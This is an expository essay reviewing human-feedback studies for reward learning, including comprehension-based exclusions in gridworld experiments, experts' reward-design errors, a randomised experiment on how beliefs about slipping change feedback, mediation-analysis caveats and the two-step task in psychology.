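Knox and colleagues chose the cut-off of 4.5 from a histogram of the scores, trying to keep standards high while retaining enough data to analyse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did the same in their later experiments, with cut-offs of 4.5 out of 7 and 3.5 out of 6. This is a reasonable way to clean a dataset, but it means that the count of 58 people with "poor comprehension" depends on the researchers' choice of cut-off as well as on the participants' answers.

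### The 35 people who passed the quiz and chose a sheep

These 35 participants had shown a fair knowledge of the rules, but each then preferred the worst outcome on the map at least once. Some may have held the belief about sheep that the quiz does not rule out, and some may have stopped paying attention. Others may have understood the task perfectly but pressed the wrong key once or missed the sheep in the animation.

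The Boltzmann model effectively doesn't account for participants pressing the wrong key. A path that hits a sheep has a regret close to 100 points, so under the model, a participant with a β of 1 would essentially never choose it over a sensible path. Real people do slip, however, and a rule that excludes them for one slip will exclude more of them as questions are added. If a participant who understands the grid has a 5% chance of slipping on each pair that includes a safe path and one that hits a sheep, the chance of getting through ten such pairs without a slip is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the rule would exclude about 40% of these participants.

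| Chance of a slip on each pair | 5 such pairs | 10 such pairs | 20 such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% excluded | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

The study actually excluded 35 of 85 participants, or 41%. A 5% slip rate over ten pairs would produce almost the same number of exclusions even if no participant misunderstood anything. The slip rate and the number of pairs are invented, so the match is a coincidence, but neither is implausible. Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 work made this kind of reward learning popular, assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of random choices between two paths are wrong, so this assumption gives a 5% error rate.

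The explanation depends on how many of these pairs each person saw. Knox and colleagues give no count, but they do describe how they selected the pairs. They collected the data in two rounds, and in the first they kept only pairs in which neither path ended the episode or both ended it in the same cell. If one path hit a sheep, the other hit the same sheep, so a participant in that round would never have had to choose between hitting a sheep and avoiding one.

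For the later round, Knox and colleagues added pairs in which one path ended the episode and the other did not, and drew 50 pairs at random for each participant. The choice involving a sheep could have come up many times in that round. If the description is complete, all 35 exclusions under the sheep rule came from this round. The round also supplied 311 of the answers that survived screening, which is about nine people at the overall average of 36 answers each. So roughly 35 of 44 people who had passed the quiz, or 80%, would have preferred a sheep at least once. This need not mean that most of them were confused, because a 5% slip rate over 31 such choices would produce the same percentage.

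Alternatively, everyone may have seen a few extra test pairs. The remaining answers from the two rounds total 1,748, while the full dataset has 1,812, and the other 64 would be one or two per person. Slips could then explain only a few of the 35, because a 5% slip rate over two pairs excludes only 10% of people. The rest would have been confused or inattentive. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which account is right.

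The excluded participants' answers could often show whether they misunderstood the task, pressed keys at random or slipped. Over ten pairs in which one option is the sheep, someone who believes that sheep earn rewards would choose the sheep nearly every time, and someone pressing keys at random would choose it about half the time. Someone who understands the rules but slips 5% of the time would have only about a 1% chance of choosing it three or more times. The quiz answers would also help, since a participant who ticked both correct answers about sheep and then chose the sheep once in ten pairs had probably slipped.

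It is unclear whether anyone outside the team can run this check. The Texas Data Repository hosts a June 2023 version of the study's data. Hatgis-Kessell's honours thesis, *A New Model of Human Preferences for Learning Reward Functions*, which is based partly on the same study, describes the collected preferences as public. Neither description shows that the files include the 93 excluded people. Knox and colleagues also deleted the worker IDs that linked each person's quiz to their preferences, so the check would be possible only if the files link them in some other way.

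### What the 50 remaining participants showed

The regret model outperformed the partial-return model on the answers of the 50 people who passed both rules, which covered 1,245 different pairs. Its average error was 0.573, compared with 0.620 for the partial-return model and 0.693 for pure guessing. These errors correspond to geometric average probabilities of 56%, 54% and 50% for the participant's actual answer.

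Some of the remaining error has causes other than confusion. The scoring counts an answer of SAME as half a vote for each path, so no model can get an error below 0.693 on such an answer. Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model, with separate weights for the value of the cell where a path started, the points collected on it and the value of the cell where it ended. This model's error was 0.548. The fitted weights implied that participants cared about the end of a path nearly as much as about the points along the way, but gave the start only about half the weight that regret requires, which a person could do even if they knew all the rules.

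Knox and colleagues then added to each model the assumption that a fixed share of the answers were random, and fitted that share to the data. To their surprise, the errors did not change even in the third decimal place. This is only weak evidence that few of the original 143 participants answered at random, because a random answer stands out only when the model is almost certain of the right one. The clearest such cases are the pairs with a sheep on one side, and the sheep rule had already removed everyone who got one of those wrong.

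The exclusions could also have affected the comparison between the two models. Suppose a van starts in a cell worth 45 points and hits a sheep on its third move. Its partial return is −52 and its regret is 97. Compared with three moves along the best route on white road, the sheep path is 49 points worse in partial return and 97 points worse in regret. If both models multiply the points by 0.3, which is close to the weights in the flexible model, one answer preferring the sheep path would add about 0.008 to the partial-return model's average error over 1,812 answers and about 0.016 to the regret model's, so six such answers would eliminate the regret model's lead.

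This sensitivity check shows that a handful of answers from people who failed the screening could matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones. It doesn't predict that regret would have lost, because fitting the data with the sheep answers included would have produced a smaller multiplier, and a term for random answers would have offset most of the harm to the fit.

Knox and colleagues' conclusion is therefore about people who knew most of the rules and never chose a path that hit a sheep. That group suits the study's question, which was how people judge paths once they know the rewards. Both models also led to near-optimal driving when trained on a tenth or more of this group's answers. The study offers much less guidance to a researcher who hires 143 workers and excludes none of them.

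### Knowing the prices and knowing what to do

Sanneman and Shah warned in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) that people may understand all the parts of a reward function and still be unable to turn them into a plan. They proposed testing understanding in four ways: asking people to explain in their own words how the robot decides, to pick out the relevant features and weight them, to choose between trajectories, and to give the best demonstration they can. The paper reported no results.

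Most of Knox and colleagues' quiz tests whether participants know the parts of the task. The comparisons test whether participants can use that knowledge, but they were also the data the experimenters wanted, and the experimenters marked them right or wrong only by the sheep rule.

Even a test of behaviour can fail to show that a participant has misunderstood the objective. Sanneman and Shah score a demonstration by dividing its total reward by the highest possible total. In the earlier example of two routes to the destination, a participant who thinks the aim is speed takes the brick road and earns 42 points, when the white road would earn 44. The resulting score of 0.95 looks like a small planning error.

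More recent evidence suggests that people without training in AI can read simple objectives well. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two ways of telling a machine what to do. A goal lists facts that should be true at the end, such as the suitcase being at its drop-off point. A reward function assigns points to actions taken while certain facts are true. The study recruited 30 people through the recruitment site Prolific, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. The tasks involved a robot carrying a suitcase, a set of blocks to stack, and a battery-powered car collecting a passenger. All three were small, with six or seven facts, four or five actions, and no randomness.

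Half of the participants, the readers, saw a correct goal or reward function and picked which of three videos matched it. The other half, the writers, watched a video of a behaviour and had to write a goal or reward function that would lead to it. Each person did all three tasks in both formats, once with goals and once with reward functions, giving 45 answers per format.

| | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
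|---|---|---|
| Reading: choose the matching video | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Writing: produce the objective | 17.8% | 46.7% |

The readers made three errors with goals and four with rewards. They did much better than the delivery-grid participants, 41% of whom failed the quiz, but their task was easier. They could see the goal or the points while answering, and they could succeed by ruling out two videos. Delivery-grid participants had to recall the prices from the practice maps and apply them to a grid of a hundred cells. The comparison suggests that forgetting and overload may account for part of the delivery-grid failure rate, but it can't show how large a part because there were only 15 readers and the tasks and scoring differed.

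The writers got goals right less than half as often as rewards, even though most of them found goals easier and goals seem the more natural way to say what one wants. The usual mistake was to include a condition that was true during the task but not at the end. For example, a participant would see the robot carry the suitcase and list "the robot is holding the suitcase" as part of the goal, although the robot had put it down by the end of the video. This made the goal impossible to achieve.

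Rani and colleagues then added animations to the videos to show when a fact stopped being true, and repeated the writing task with five new people. They got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards correct. Five people is a very small sample, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the rise in correct goals from 18% to 73%. The original participants had probably known what they wanted the robot to do but misunderstood what they were supposed to write on the form. An experimenter who saw only the first answers could have concluded that people are bad at stating goals, but the display caused much of the trouble.

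### Experts who wrote the wrong reward

Writing rewards is difficult for specialists too. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), gave 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The goal is for the agent to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step.

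The experts had to set four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One of them chose these:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and never eat, even though they sensibly rank being fed and watered highest and having neither lowest. An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, and it collects 0.3 points on every step. If it leaves for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose a point per step instead. The delivery grid avoids this problem because driving over coins never makes a profit there.

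Booth and colleagues tested every expert's final reward function with the food and water in different places. The right behaviour resulted from 83% of the reward functions when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but from only 47% when they were in opposite corners and as far apart as possible. Distance matters because the agent can become thirsty on the way from water to food. In the smaller of the study's two grids, that walk took between three and nine steps, and an agent has a 27% chance of becoming thirsty over three steps and a 61% chance over nine. Overall, 53% of the experts wrote a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least one layout.

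The experts had not misread the grid. While talking aloud as they worked, 83% in effect ranked the four states from best to worst. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, though the agent maximises their total. Booth and colleagues also gave the experts a reason to experiment by paying a bonus for the best-performing agents, and some added points hoping to make the agent learn faster. The extra points were unnecessary because every available algorithm could learn from the plain rule of one point per step without hunger.

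The 53% is a poor estimate of how many participants misread a reward function, because it comes from people writing one. Writing a reward function requires anticipating the best behaviour under it in every layout, including behaviour that nobody had in mind. Most reward-learning experiments instead ask participants to read a reward function, which means working out what follows from numbers that are already correct. A participant comparing two short paths only has to say which is better.

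Participants making comparisons could still judge each state by itself, as the experts did. They would then look at what the van passes on its three moves and ignore where it ends up, which is how the partial-return model describes people. In the retained answers from the delivery grid, however, participants put a lot of weight on the final cell, which suggests that they did not generally judge this way.

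### Exclusion rates in other studies

*Assessing Policy Updates*, by Knox and colleagues, describes its exclusions in more detail than most gridworld studies. After a tutorial, a comprehension quiz and three practice games, participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. The researchers recruited 308 people and excluded 28, either for giving no relevant corrections or for failing an attention check. The paper doesn't list failing the quiz as a reason for exclusion.

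Two studies from outside reward learning are useful for contrast. *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (2025) reports on 28 students who played a game in which one player communicates with another and barriers can get in the way. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) examines how people judge solutions to combinatorial problems and did not use a gridworld. It reports an exploratory study followed by a confirmatory one with the same exclusion criteria, and it used catch trials, which are questions that check whether participants are paying attention.

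| Study | Recruited | Excluded | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and colleagues | 143 | 93 (65%) | Low quiz score; preferred hitting a sheep |
| *Assessing Policy Updates* | 308 | 28 (9%) | No relevant corrections; failed attention check |
| *The role of joint utility* | 28 | 7 (25%) | Unfinished; repeated quiz failure; not serious; poor choices in easy trials |
| *Unpacking Interpretability*, exploratory | 117 | 44 (38%) | Unfinished; failed both catch trials; misused a response button |
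| *Unpacking Interpretability*, confirmatory | 90 | 17 (19%) | The same, and one person on a mobile phone or similar device |

The range from 9% to 65% mostly reflects differences in the exclusion rules and the tasks. Knox and colleagues excluded people for not knowing the grid, while *Assessing Policy Updates* excluded people for not taking part properly. Knox and colleagues also made it hard to find the best behaviour from most cells, whereas *Assessing Policy Updates* deliberately made the agent's mistakes easy to spot.

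The denominators also differ. Knox and colleagues' 143 participants all finished the session, so the count omits anyone who gave up during the practice maps, and confused people are probably more likely to give up. The other two teams counted people who did not finish among their exclusions.

Exclusion rates can vary widely even when the rules stay the same. In the exploratory study for *Unpacking Interpretability*, 14 people failed both catch trials, compared with one in the confirmatory study. An exclusion rate from a single round of recruitment is therefore weak evidence of how often people in general misread a task.

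The students' exclusions come closest to separating the causes. Four of the 28 failed to make the best choice in more than a quarter of the control trials. All four had passed the quiz, which was required to start the game. When the researchers asked participants whether they had been serious, two of these four said they hadn't. The other two said they had, yet they still chose badly. Four people are far too few to generalise from, but the question takes little effort to ask, and answers to it from Knox and colleagues' 35 would have been informative.

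None of these records measures how misunderstanding affects the feedback. A participant who scored 4 on the quiz may have answered nearly every comparison as an expert would, because the rules they got wrong hardly came up, while one who scored 6 may have mistaken the largest penalty on the map for a reward. A low exclusion rate does not mean that the feedback was good, either. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, 26% of the updates in the group whose corrections took effect automatically failed to improve the agent even on the board that the participant had corrected. Misunderstanding is one possible cause. Another is that the system could only switch between a few ready-made agents, and perhaps none of them matched what the participant wanted.

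People who pass a quiz are likely to differ from people who fail it in attention, effort and planning skill as well as in their beliefs, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of a belief. To do that, an experimenter has to assign the belief at random.

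## A randomised experiment that changed what participants believed

In an experiment presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, Shaheen and colleagues told randomly chosen participants that the ground was slippery and told the rest that it was stable, then compared the two groups' feedback. Both groups had the same goal, to get Elfie the elf to the cookie without going over a cliff. A learner that makes the matched-dynamics assumption would have to attribute any difference between the groups to preferences or noise.

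The 211 participants were mostly students at Arizona State University, with an average age of 20 and little familiarity with AI. About two thirds took part for course credit, and the rest answered online advertisements and received five dollars. A typical session lasted a little over 20 minutes.

### Maps, scenery and text

Shaheen and colleagues made 20 maps of 6 by 12 cells, each with between 12 and 25 holes. Elfie started in one corner, and the cookie was at the other end of the same row. For each map, the researchers calculated the best behaviour for ground where Elfie never slips and for ground where any tile beside a hole has a 1/3 chance of sending Elfie into it. They chose maps on which the two best paths shared their first three steps and then moved far apart, so that they could infer from a participant's choice which rules the participant had in mind.

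Participants first saw pictures of two kinds of scenery, dry yellow grass and snow-covered ice. The researchers then assigned each person one of the two at random. Before reading anything about slipping, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on each of two plans, one that ran beside the cliffs and one that stayed well away from them. They also drew some routes of their own. These ratings and routes gave the researchers a baseline for each person's beliefs and habits.

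Participants then saw a message that more information had arrived, followed by one of two texts, again chosen at random. The stable text told participants to relax, because cliff edges were completely safe. The slippery text told them to be careful, because the tiles sloped towards the cliffs and Elfie could slip off an edge. Both texts said that tiles away from the cliffs were always safe.

Participants then rated the two plans again and played the comparison, correction and stopping games in random order. Each game had one practice map and five real maps. In the correction and stopping games, three of the five starting plans conflicted with the scenery, so a participant who accepted every plan would not appear to be following the scenery.

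Elfie never carried out any of these plans. Anyone who saw her cross several icy edges without falling might have stopped believing that the ice was slippery, and the researchers would no longer have known what that person believed while giving feedback. Participants had to answer two questions showing that they understood the plans were not carried out, and anyone who failed three times left the study. The check came before the text, so it couldn't remove more people from one text group than from the other.

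### Turning beliefs and paths into numbers

The measure of belief was the second rating of the plan beside the cliffs. For feedback, the researchers measured how close each participant's paths came to the best path on slippery ground and how far they were from the best path on stable ground:

feedback score = (distance from stable-ground path + 125 − distance from slippery-ground path) / 2

The distances are averages over the five maps in a game. They come from dynamic time warping, a method that pairs up the points on two paths, even if the paths differ in length, and adds up the gaps between the paired points. The number 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the edge of the map.

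Suppose the two best paths are 60 units apart. A participant whose paths match the slippery-ground path exactly scores (60 + 125 − 0) / 2 = 92.5, and one whose paths match the stable-ground path exactly scores (0 + 125 − 60) / 2 = 32.5. A higher score means more cautious feedback. The researchers rescaled the ratings and feedback scores into standard deviations, a measure of how widely the participants' scores vary.

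### How mediation analysis works

Comparing the two text groups shows whether the text changed the feedback. To find out whether it did so by changing what participants believed, Shaheen and colleagues used mediation analysis. This method divides the effect of a treatment into a part that works through an intermediate step, called the mediator, and a part that doesn't. The treatment is the text, the mediator is the slipping rating, and the outcome is the feedback score.

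Suppose, as an invented example, that people who read the stable text rate slipping two points lower than people who read the slippery text, and that among people who read the same text, each extra rating point goes with a feedback score five units higher. The difference in belief then accounts for 2 × 5 = 10 units of the difference in feedback, which is the indirect effect. If the two groups actually differ by 15 units, the other 5 are the direct effect, which is the difference that would remain between two people who read different texts but gave the same rating.

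The researchers analysed each scenery separately and adjusted for the baseline answers. To estimate the uncertainty in the indirect effect, they drew 20,000 plausible values for each of its two links, multiplied them in pairs, and took the middle 95% of the products.

| | Grassy scenery | Icy scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the text on the slipping rating | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in feedback per unit of rating | 0.448 | 0.356 |
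| Indirect effect (the product of the two) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |
| Sum of indirect and direct effects | −1.07 | −0.99 |
| Share carried by the rating | 56% | 33% |

The effects of the text are negative because they describe the change from the slippery text to the stable one. The stable text lowered the slipping rating, and people with lower ratings gave less cautious feedback, so the indirect effect is a reduction in caution. The negative direct effect means that readers of the stable text were less cautious than readers of the slippery text who gave the same rating.

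### What the random assignment supports

The text changed feedback by about one standard deviation in both sceneries. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the slippery text would give more cautious feedback than a randomly chosen reader of the stable text about 80% of the time. This is the most secure result in the study, because participants were randomly assigned to the texts.

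In the icy scenery, the text had a smaller effect on participants' beliefs. They may have found stable ice harder to believe in than slippery grass, but the experiment didn't test this. In both sceneries, participants who had treated the cliff edge as dangerous in their baseline ratings still tended to rate slipping as more likely than others did after reading the text.

The split between indirect and direct effects is much less certain than the total effects. If the totals are taken as exact, the intervals for the indirect effect mean that the rating could carry from 27% to 86% of the total effect on grass and from 15% to 55% on ice. These ranges account only for sampling error, and the split also depends on assumptions that random assignment of the text does not guarantee.

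### The rating was not random

Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, explain that randomising a treatment protects its links to the mediator and the outcome from confounders, which are common causes that make two things vary together, but doesn't protect the link between the mediator and the outcome. In the Elfie experiment, the researchers assigned the texts but participants chose their own ratings. The figure of 0.448 comes from comparing people who read the same text but rated slipping differently, and these people may have differed in other ways.

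Participants may, for example, have differed in how carefully they read. Careful readers of the slippery text would rate slipping as likely and pick cautious paths, while careful readers of the stable text would rate it as unlikely and pick short paths. People who skipped the text would show weaker versions of these patterns. Higher ratings would then go with more cautious feedback within each group, even if careful readers were only following the text and their beliefs had no effect on their feedback. The baseline answers can't fully correct for this, because participants gave them before they were given the text.

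The text could also have introduced a confounder. The heading of the slippery text began "BE CAREFUL!" and the heading of the stable text began "Relax". A participant who felt alarmed might have rated every danger higher and kept away from cliffs without forming a definite belief about how often Elfie would slip. Schuler and colleagues describe the assumption that there are no such confounders as particularly stringent.

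The experiment does better than most mediation studies in other respects. The text came first, then the rating, then the games. Schuler and colleagues cite a review of 206 mediation analyses in psychology and psychiatry in which only about a quarter had the cause, mediator and outcome in the right order, and fewer than half of the papers adjusted for confounders. They also recommend sensitivity analyses, which estimate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Shaheen and colleagues report none, but they published their code and anonymised data, so other researchers could add one.

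Double randomisation would give stronger evidence. In this design, mentioned in *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, researchers randomise the treatment in one experiment and the mediator in another. Researchers can't set a belief directly, but in the second experiment they could change it without using the text, perhaps by showing participants a different character crossing similar edges, with the number of falls chosen at random. If participants' feedback then changed by about the same amount per unit of rating as in the first experiment, careful reading and alarming headings would be much less plausible explanations.

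### Belief, compliance and a single question

Shaheen and colleagues recognised that participants might simply do what the text seemed to suggest. They tried to prevent this by describing how the ground behaves instead of giving commands such as "choose the longer path". Most of the wording does this, but "BE CAREFUL!" is a command, and in a game about cliffs it fairly clearly implies staying away from the edge.

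Research on participants who try to please experimenters is somewhat reassuring. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 participants what the researchers expected to find. This changed what participants thought the hypothesis was, but did not significantly affect how they shared money, judged a moral dilemma or felt about a social group. Any effect was probably smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis, mostly of students tested in person, found an average effect of about 0.21 standard deviations.

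Both figures are well below the Elfie experiment's total effect of about 1, and also below the direct effects of 0.475 and 0.662. The comparison isn't exact, because Woodley and colleagues' participants often had their own reasons to behave a certain way, such as keeping the money, while Elfie's helpers received their credit or five dollars whichever path they chose. Explicit requests can also have larger effects. In one set of economic games that Woodley and colleagues discuss, telling participants "You will do us a favor if you do X" changed behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations.

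Compliance could also affect the rating. A participant who has just read that edges are completely safe may rate slipping as unlikely because that seems to be the right answer. If they then choose short paths for the same reason, their answers and choices will add to the indirect effect, even if they never formed a belief about the ground.

Measurement error has the opposite effect. A single answer on a five-point scale is a crude measure of belief. Someone who expects Elfie to fall from a third of edge tiles and someone who expects her to fall from nearly all of them may both answer 5. Differences that the rating misses can still influence feedback, and the analysis counts that influence as part of the direct effect. In an example from Schuler and colleagues, a scale with a reliability of 0.80, which researchers often consider acceptable, makes the estimated indirect effect about 20% too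 small.

| Share carried by belief | Grassy scenery | Icy scenery |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 56% | 33% |
| If error hid 20% of the indirect effect | 69% | 41% |

The reliability of the slipping rating is unknown, so the second row is only an illustration. The real loss could be greater, especially on grass, where the text explains more of the variation in ratings and so random error makes up a larger part of what remains. A direct effect is therefore weak evidence that something other than belief had an effect. The 56% and 33% are rough figures, since confounding could make the indirect effect too large and measurement error could make it too small.

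### When the mediator is also a check on the manipulation

The slipping rating also serves as a manipulation check, a measure of whether the text changed the intended belief. In *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, Han and Lee (2024) used simulations to study what happens when researchers use such a check as the mediator. They varied how completely a treatment determined people's psychological state and how accurately the check measured that state. In every simulation, the state itself was related to the outcome.

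A successful experiment could make the analysis fail. If the treatment completely determined the state and the check was nearly perfect, the treatment and the check were almost the same variable, so the analysis could not reliably separate their effects. Depending on the other settings, it detected an indirect effect in about 10% to 100% of the simulated experiments, and the estimated effect sometimes had the wrong sign.

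The Elfie experiment is some way from this extreme. The text's effects on the rating imply that the two have a correlation of roughly 0.66 on grass and 0.46 on ice. The indirect and direct effects also have the same sign, whereas opposite signs are one of the warnings Han and Lee describe.

A correlation of 0.66 could arise because the text left people with quite different beliefs, which the rating measured accurately, or because it gave nearly everyone the same belief, which the rating measured poorly. The published figures don't show which happened here. Han and Lee found that mediation analysis worked well when a treatment left large differences between people and could mislead when it left few. They recommend testing a manipulation in a separate experiment, which would also avoid drawing participants' attention to slipping just before they give feedback.

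### Did all three kinds of feedback respond equally?

Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between comparisons, corrections and stopping in either the effect of the rating on feedback or the direct effect of the text. They conclude that changing the kind of feedback would not remove the problem. This is plausible, since participants in every game need a belief about slipping to judge a planned route.

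But a non-significant difference can mean either that the effects are nearly the same or that the data are too imprecise to distinguish them, so it is not evidence of equality. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend equivalence testing to show that effects are nearly the same. The researcher first decides how large a difference would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. At the usual 5% significance level, the test succeeds if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the chosen limits.

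Shaheen and colleagues give p-values for the kinds of feedback, but not the intervals needed to test for equivalence. They do give an interval for the two sceneries. The indirect effect was 0.267 stronger on grass, with a 95% interval from 0.641 stronger to 0.102 weaker. The corresponding 90% interval runs from about 0.58 stronger to 0.05 weaker, so the sceneries count as equivalent only if a difference of 0.58 is considered unimportant. The average indirect effect across both sceneries was 0.460. The data show that the effect was present in both, but it could have been several times stronger on grass.

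### From changed feedback to a wrong reward

Shaheen and colleagues' experiment shows that beliefs about the ground can change feedback. They did not train a reward model on the feedback, so they did not measure how much these changes would distort a learned reward. The distortion would also depend on which quantities the learner could adjust.

Elfie never moved along a planned route, so the maps had no true dynamics for either text to contradict and, strictly speaking, no participant held a false belief. A mismatch would appear only if a learner assumed that the ground was stable while interpreting feedback from people who had read that it was slippery. A researcher could test this with the public data by giving a learner the stable rules and the slippery group's choices, estimating a penalty for edge tiles, and repeating the procedure with the stable group's choices. The difference between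 the two penalties would directly estimate how much the text distorted the learned reward.

The size of the effect is also a poor guide to ordinary misunderstandings. Shaheen and colleagues describe their texts as explicit and drastic, and real misconceptions may be subtler. They also note that planning around dangerous edges may be harder than planning a short route, and that they did not examine whether this affected the results.

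Outside this experiment, people can often watch an agent act, which might correct their beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching would always be enough. Someone who thinks edges are slippery may stop Elfie whenever she approaches one, and so never see her cross safely. Even someone who does see it may decide she was lucky. In the icy scenery, feedback was 0.17 standard deviations more cautious in the first game than in the third, although participants had seen no evidence about slipping in between. Fatigue or practice could explain a change that small.

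### Beliefs about the agent

Participants can also be wrong about the agent's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar et al., *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) reports an experiment on such beliefs. The researchers primed two groups with driving videos before asking for their preferences. One group's videos suggested that the agent was a safe driver, and the other's suggested that it was an unsafe one. A third group received no priming.

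The preferences of the safe and unsafe groups differed, with a p-value of 0.015 and a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the chance that they score lower. A value of 0.31 means the person from the higher-scoring group scores higher about 66% of the time, if ties count as half. The corresponding figure for Elfie's two texts was about 80%, though the tasks and scores are too different for a close comparison.

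Neither primed group differed significantly from the unprimed group. Unprimed participants may have fallen between the two primed groups, with each type of priming shifting preferences slightly in opposite directions. The analysis covered 138 people, or about 46 per group if the groups were equal. With groups of that size, a difference half as large as the one between safe and unsafe priming would usually not be significant. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs about an agent can influence preferences, but not whether the safe videos, the unsafe ones or both were responsible.

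Dandekar and colleagues chose driving because people already know its rules. Even so, screening, which included attention checks, removed 44% of participants, leaving 146 of 259. Few of those removed can have misunderstood the driving setting. Inattention may therefore also explain a good part of the exclusions in gridworld studies, although those studies recruited different participants and used different screening rules.

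A belief about the agent and a belief about the world can lead to the same feedback. In the earlier example of two paths past a cliff, the near path was worth about −70 to someone who thought there was a 1/3 chance of slipping on each edge tile. Suppose another participant is sure that the ground is firm but thinks the walker is clumsy and has a 1/3 chance of stumbling off each edge tile. The near path is again worth about −70, and the participant again chooses the far one. The slipping rating in the Elfie experiment would not distinguish these two people either, because someone could give a high rating if they thought the ground was slippery or if they thought the elf was clumsy.

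The two beliefs affect different parts of the formulas. A false belief about the ground changes the participant's internal model, and a belief about the walker changes which moves the participant expects. Regret makes sense as a model of people's judgements only if they expect the agent to behave as well as possible after the path ends. Dandekar and colleagues instead propose a model in which people judge a path by what they expect this particular agent to do next.

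It is also harder to say what a participant should believe about an agent than about a gridworld's rules. The rules stay the same throughout an experiment, so the researcher can explain them once, but an agent's skill changes as it trains. A participant who rightly considers the agent clumsy at the start may be wrong to think so by the end. Telling everyone to assume a perfect agent is a risky solution. In Dandekar and colleagues' simulations, preferences based on that assumption often led to worse results, because the trained agent could not always do what a perfect one would.

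## Psychology experiments in which misunderstanding was taken for a way of learning

Psychologists have met the same ambiguity in the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011 to study how people learn from rewards. Researchers generally took participants' choices as evidence that people mix planning with habit. In a 2018 conference poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare proposed that participants might only be planning, but with a wrong internal model of the task.

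### How the task works

On each trial, a participant first chooses between two symbols, here called left and right. Left leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time. Right does the reverse. On either screen, the participant then chooses between two options that each give a reward or nothing. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (Lei and Solway, 2022) describes a typical version, in which each option's chance of giving a reward drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning throughout the 201 trials.

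Suppose a participant chooses left, reaches blue, where left rarely leads, and gets a reward. A habit-like ("model-free") learner repeats whatever came before a reward, so it becomes more likely to choose left again. A planner ("model-based") knows that right usually leads to blue, so it becomes more likely to choose right. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) use this example in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*.

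The numbers are easy to follow if each screen has only one option. Say the learner values everything at 0.5 to begin with and moves a value halfway towards 1 after a reward, or halfway towards 0 after none. The reward at blue raises the planner's value for blue to 0.75, which gives:

left = 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

right = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The habit-like learner ignores the screens and raises its value for left to 0.75, while right stays at 0.5. The two learners differ only after rare transitions.

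| What happened on the last trial | Habit-like learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual route, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare route, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare route, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

Researchers therefore calculate two quantities. The reward effect is how much a reward makes people repeat their first choice, whichever route they took. The interaction is how much this depends on the route. In the standard task, a habit-like learner shows only a reward effect and a planner shows only an interaction, while people usually show both.

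Researchers also fit a hybrid model, in which the value of a first choice is w × (planner's value) + (1 − w) × (habit-like learner's value), with w ranging from 0 (pure habit) to 1 (pure planning). Lei and Solway say this model is usually interpreted as two brain systems working in parallel, with their outputs added together. Other researchers have used the same analysis to link obsessive-compulsive disorder, substance use and binge eating to weaker planning, so misinterpreting w could affect how psychologists understand these conditions.

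### How a planner can look like a creature of habit

The idea that participants had wrong models of the task came from an experiment on habits. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, an essay about the research, reports that rewards had negative effects on participants' choices, which neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. The researchers concluded that participants must have misunderstood the task. The essay mentions ample evidence that people often form wrong models of it, but does not say which false beliefs were common.

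Feher da Silva and Hare simulated two possibilities. One planner moved its values 80% of the way towards each result after usual transitions, but only 20% after rare ones. A person might do this if they thought arriving somewhere by accident made the result less informative. If the starting values are the same as before and the last choice was left, the effect on the next choice is as follows.

| What happened after choosing left | Change in left's lead, ordinary planner | Change in left's lead, planner that discounts rare routes |
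|---|---|---|
| Usual route, reward | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Usual route, no reward | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Rare route, reward | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Rare route, no reward | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The two rewarded rows cancel out for the ordinary planner but average +0.06 for the other planner, so a reward makes that planner more likely to repeat its choice overall. Researchers would normally attribute this reward effect to habit, but that planner has no habits.

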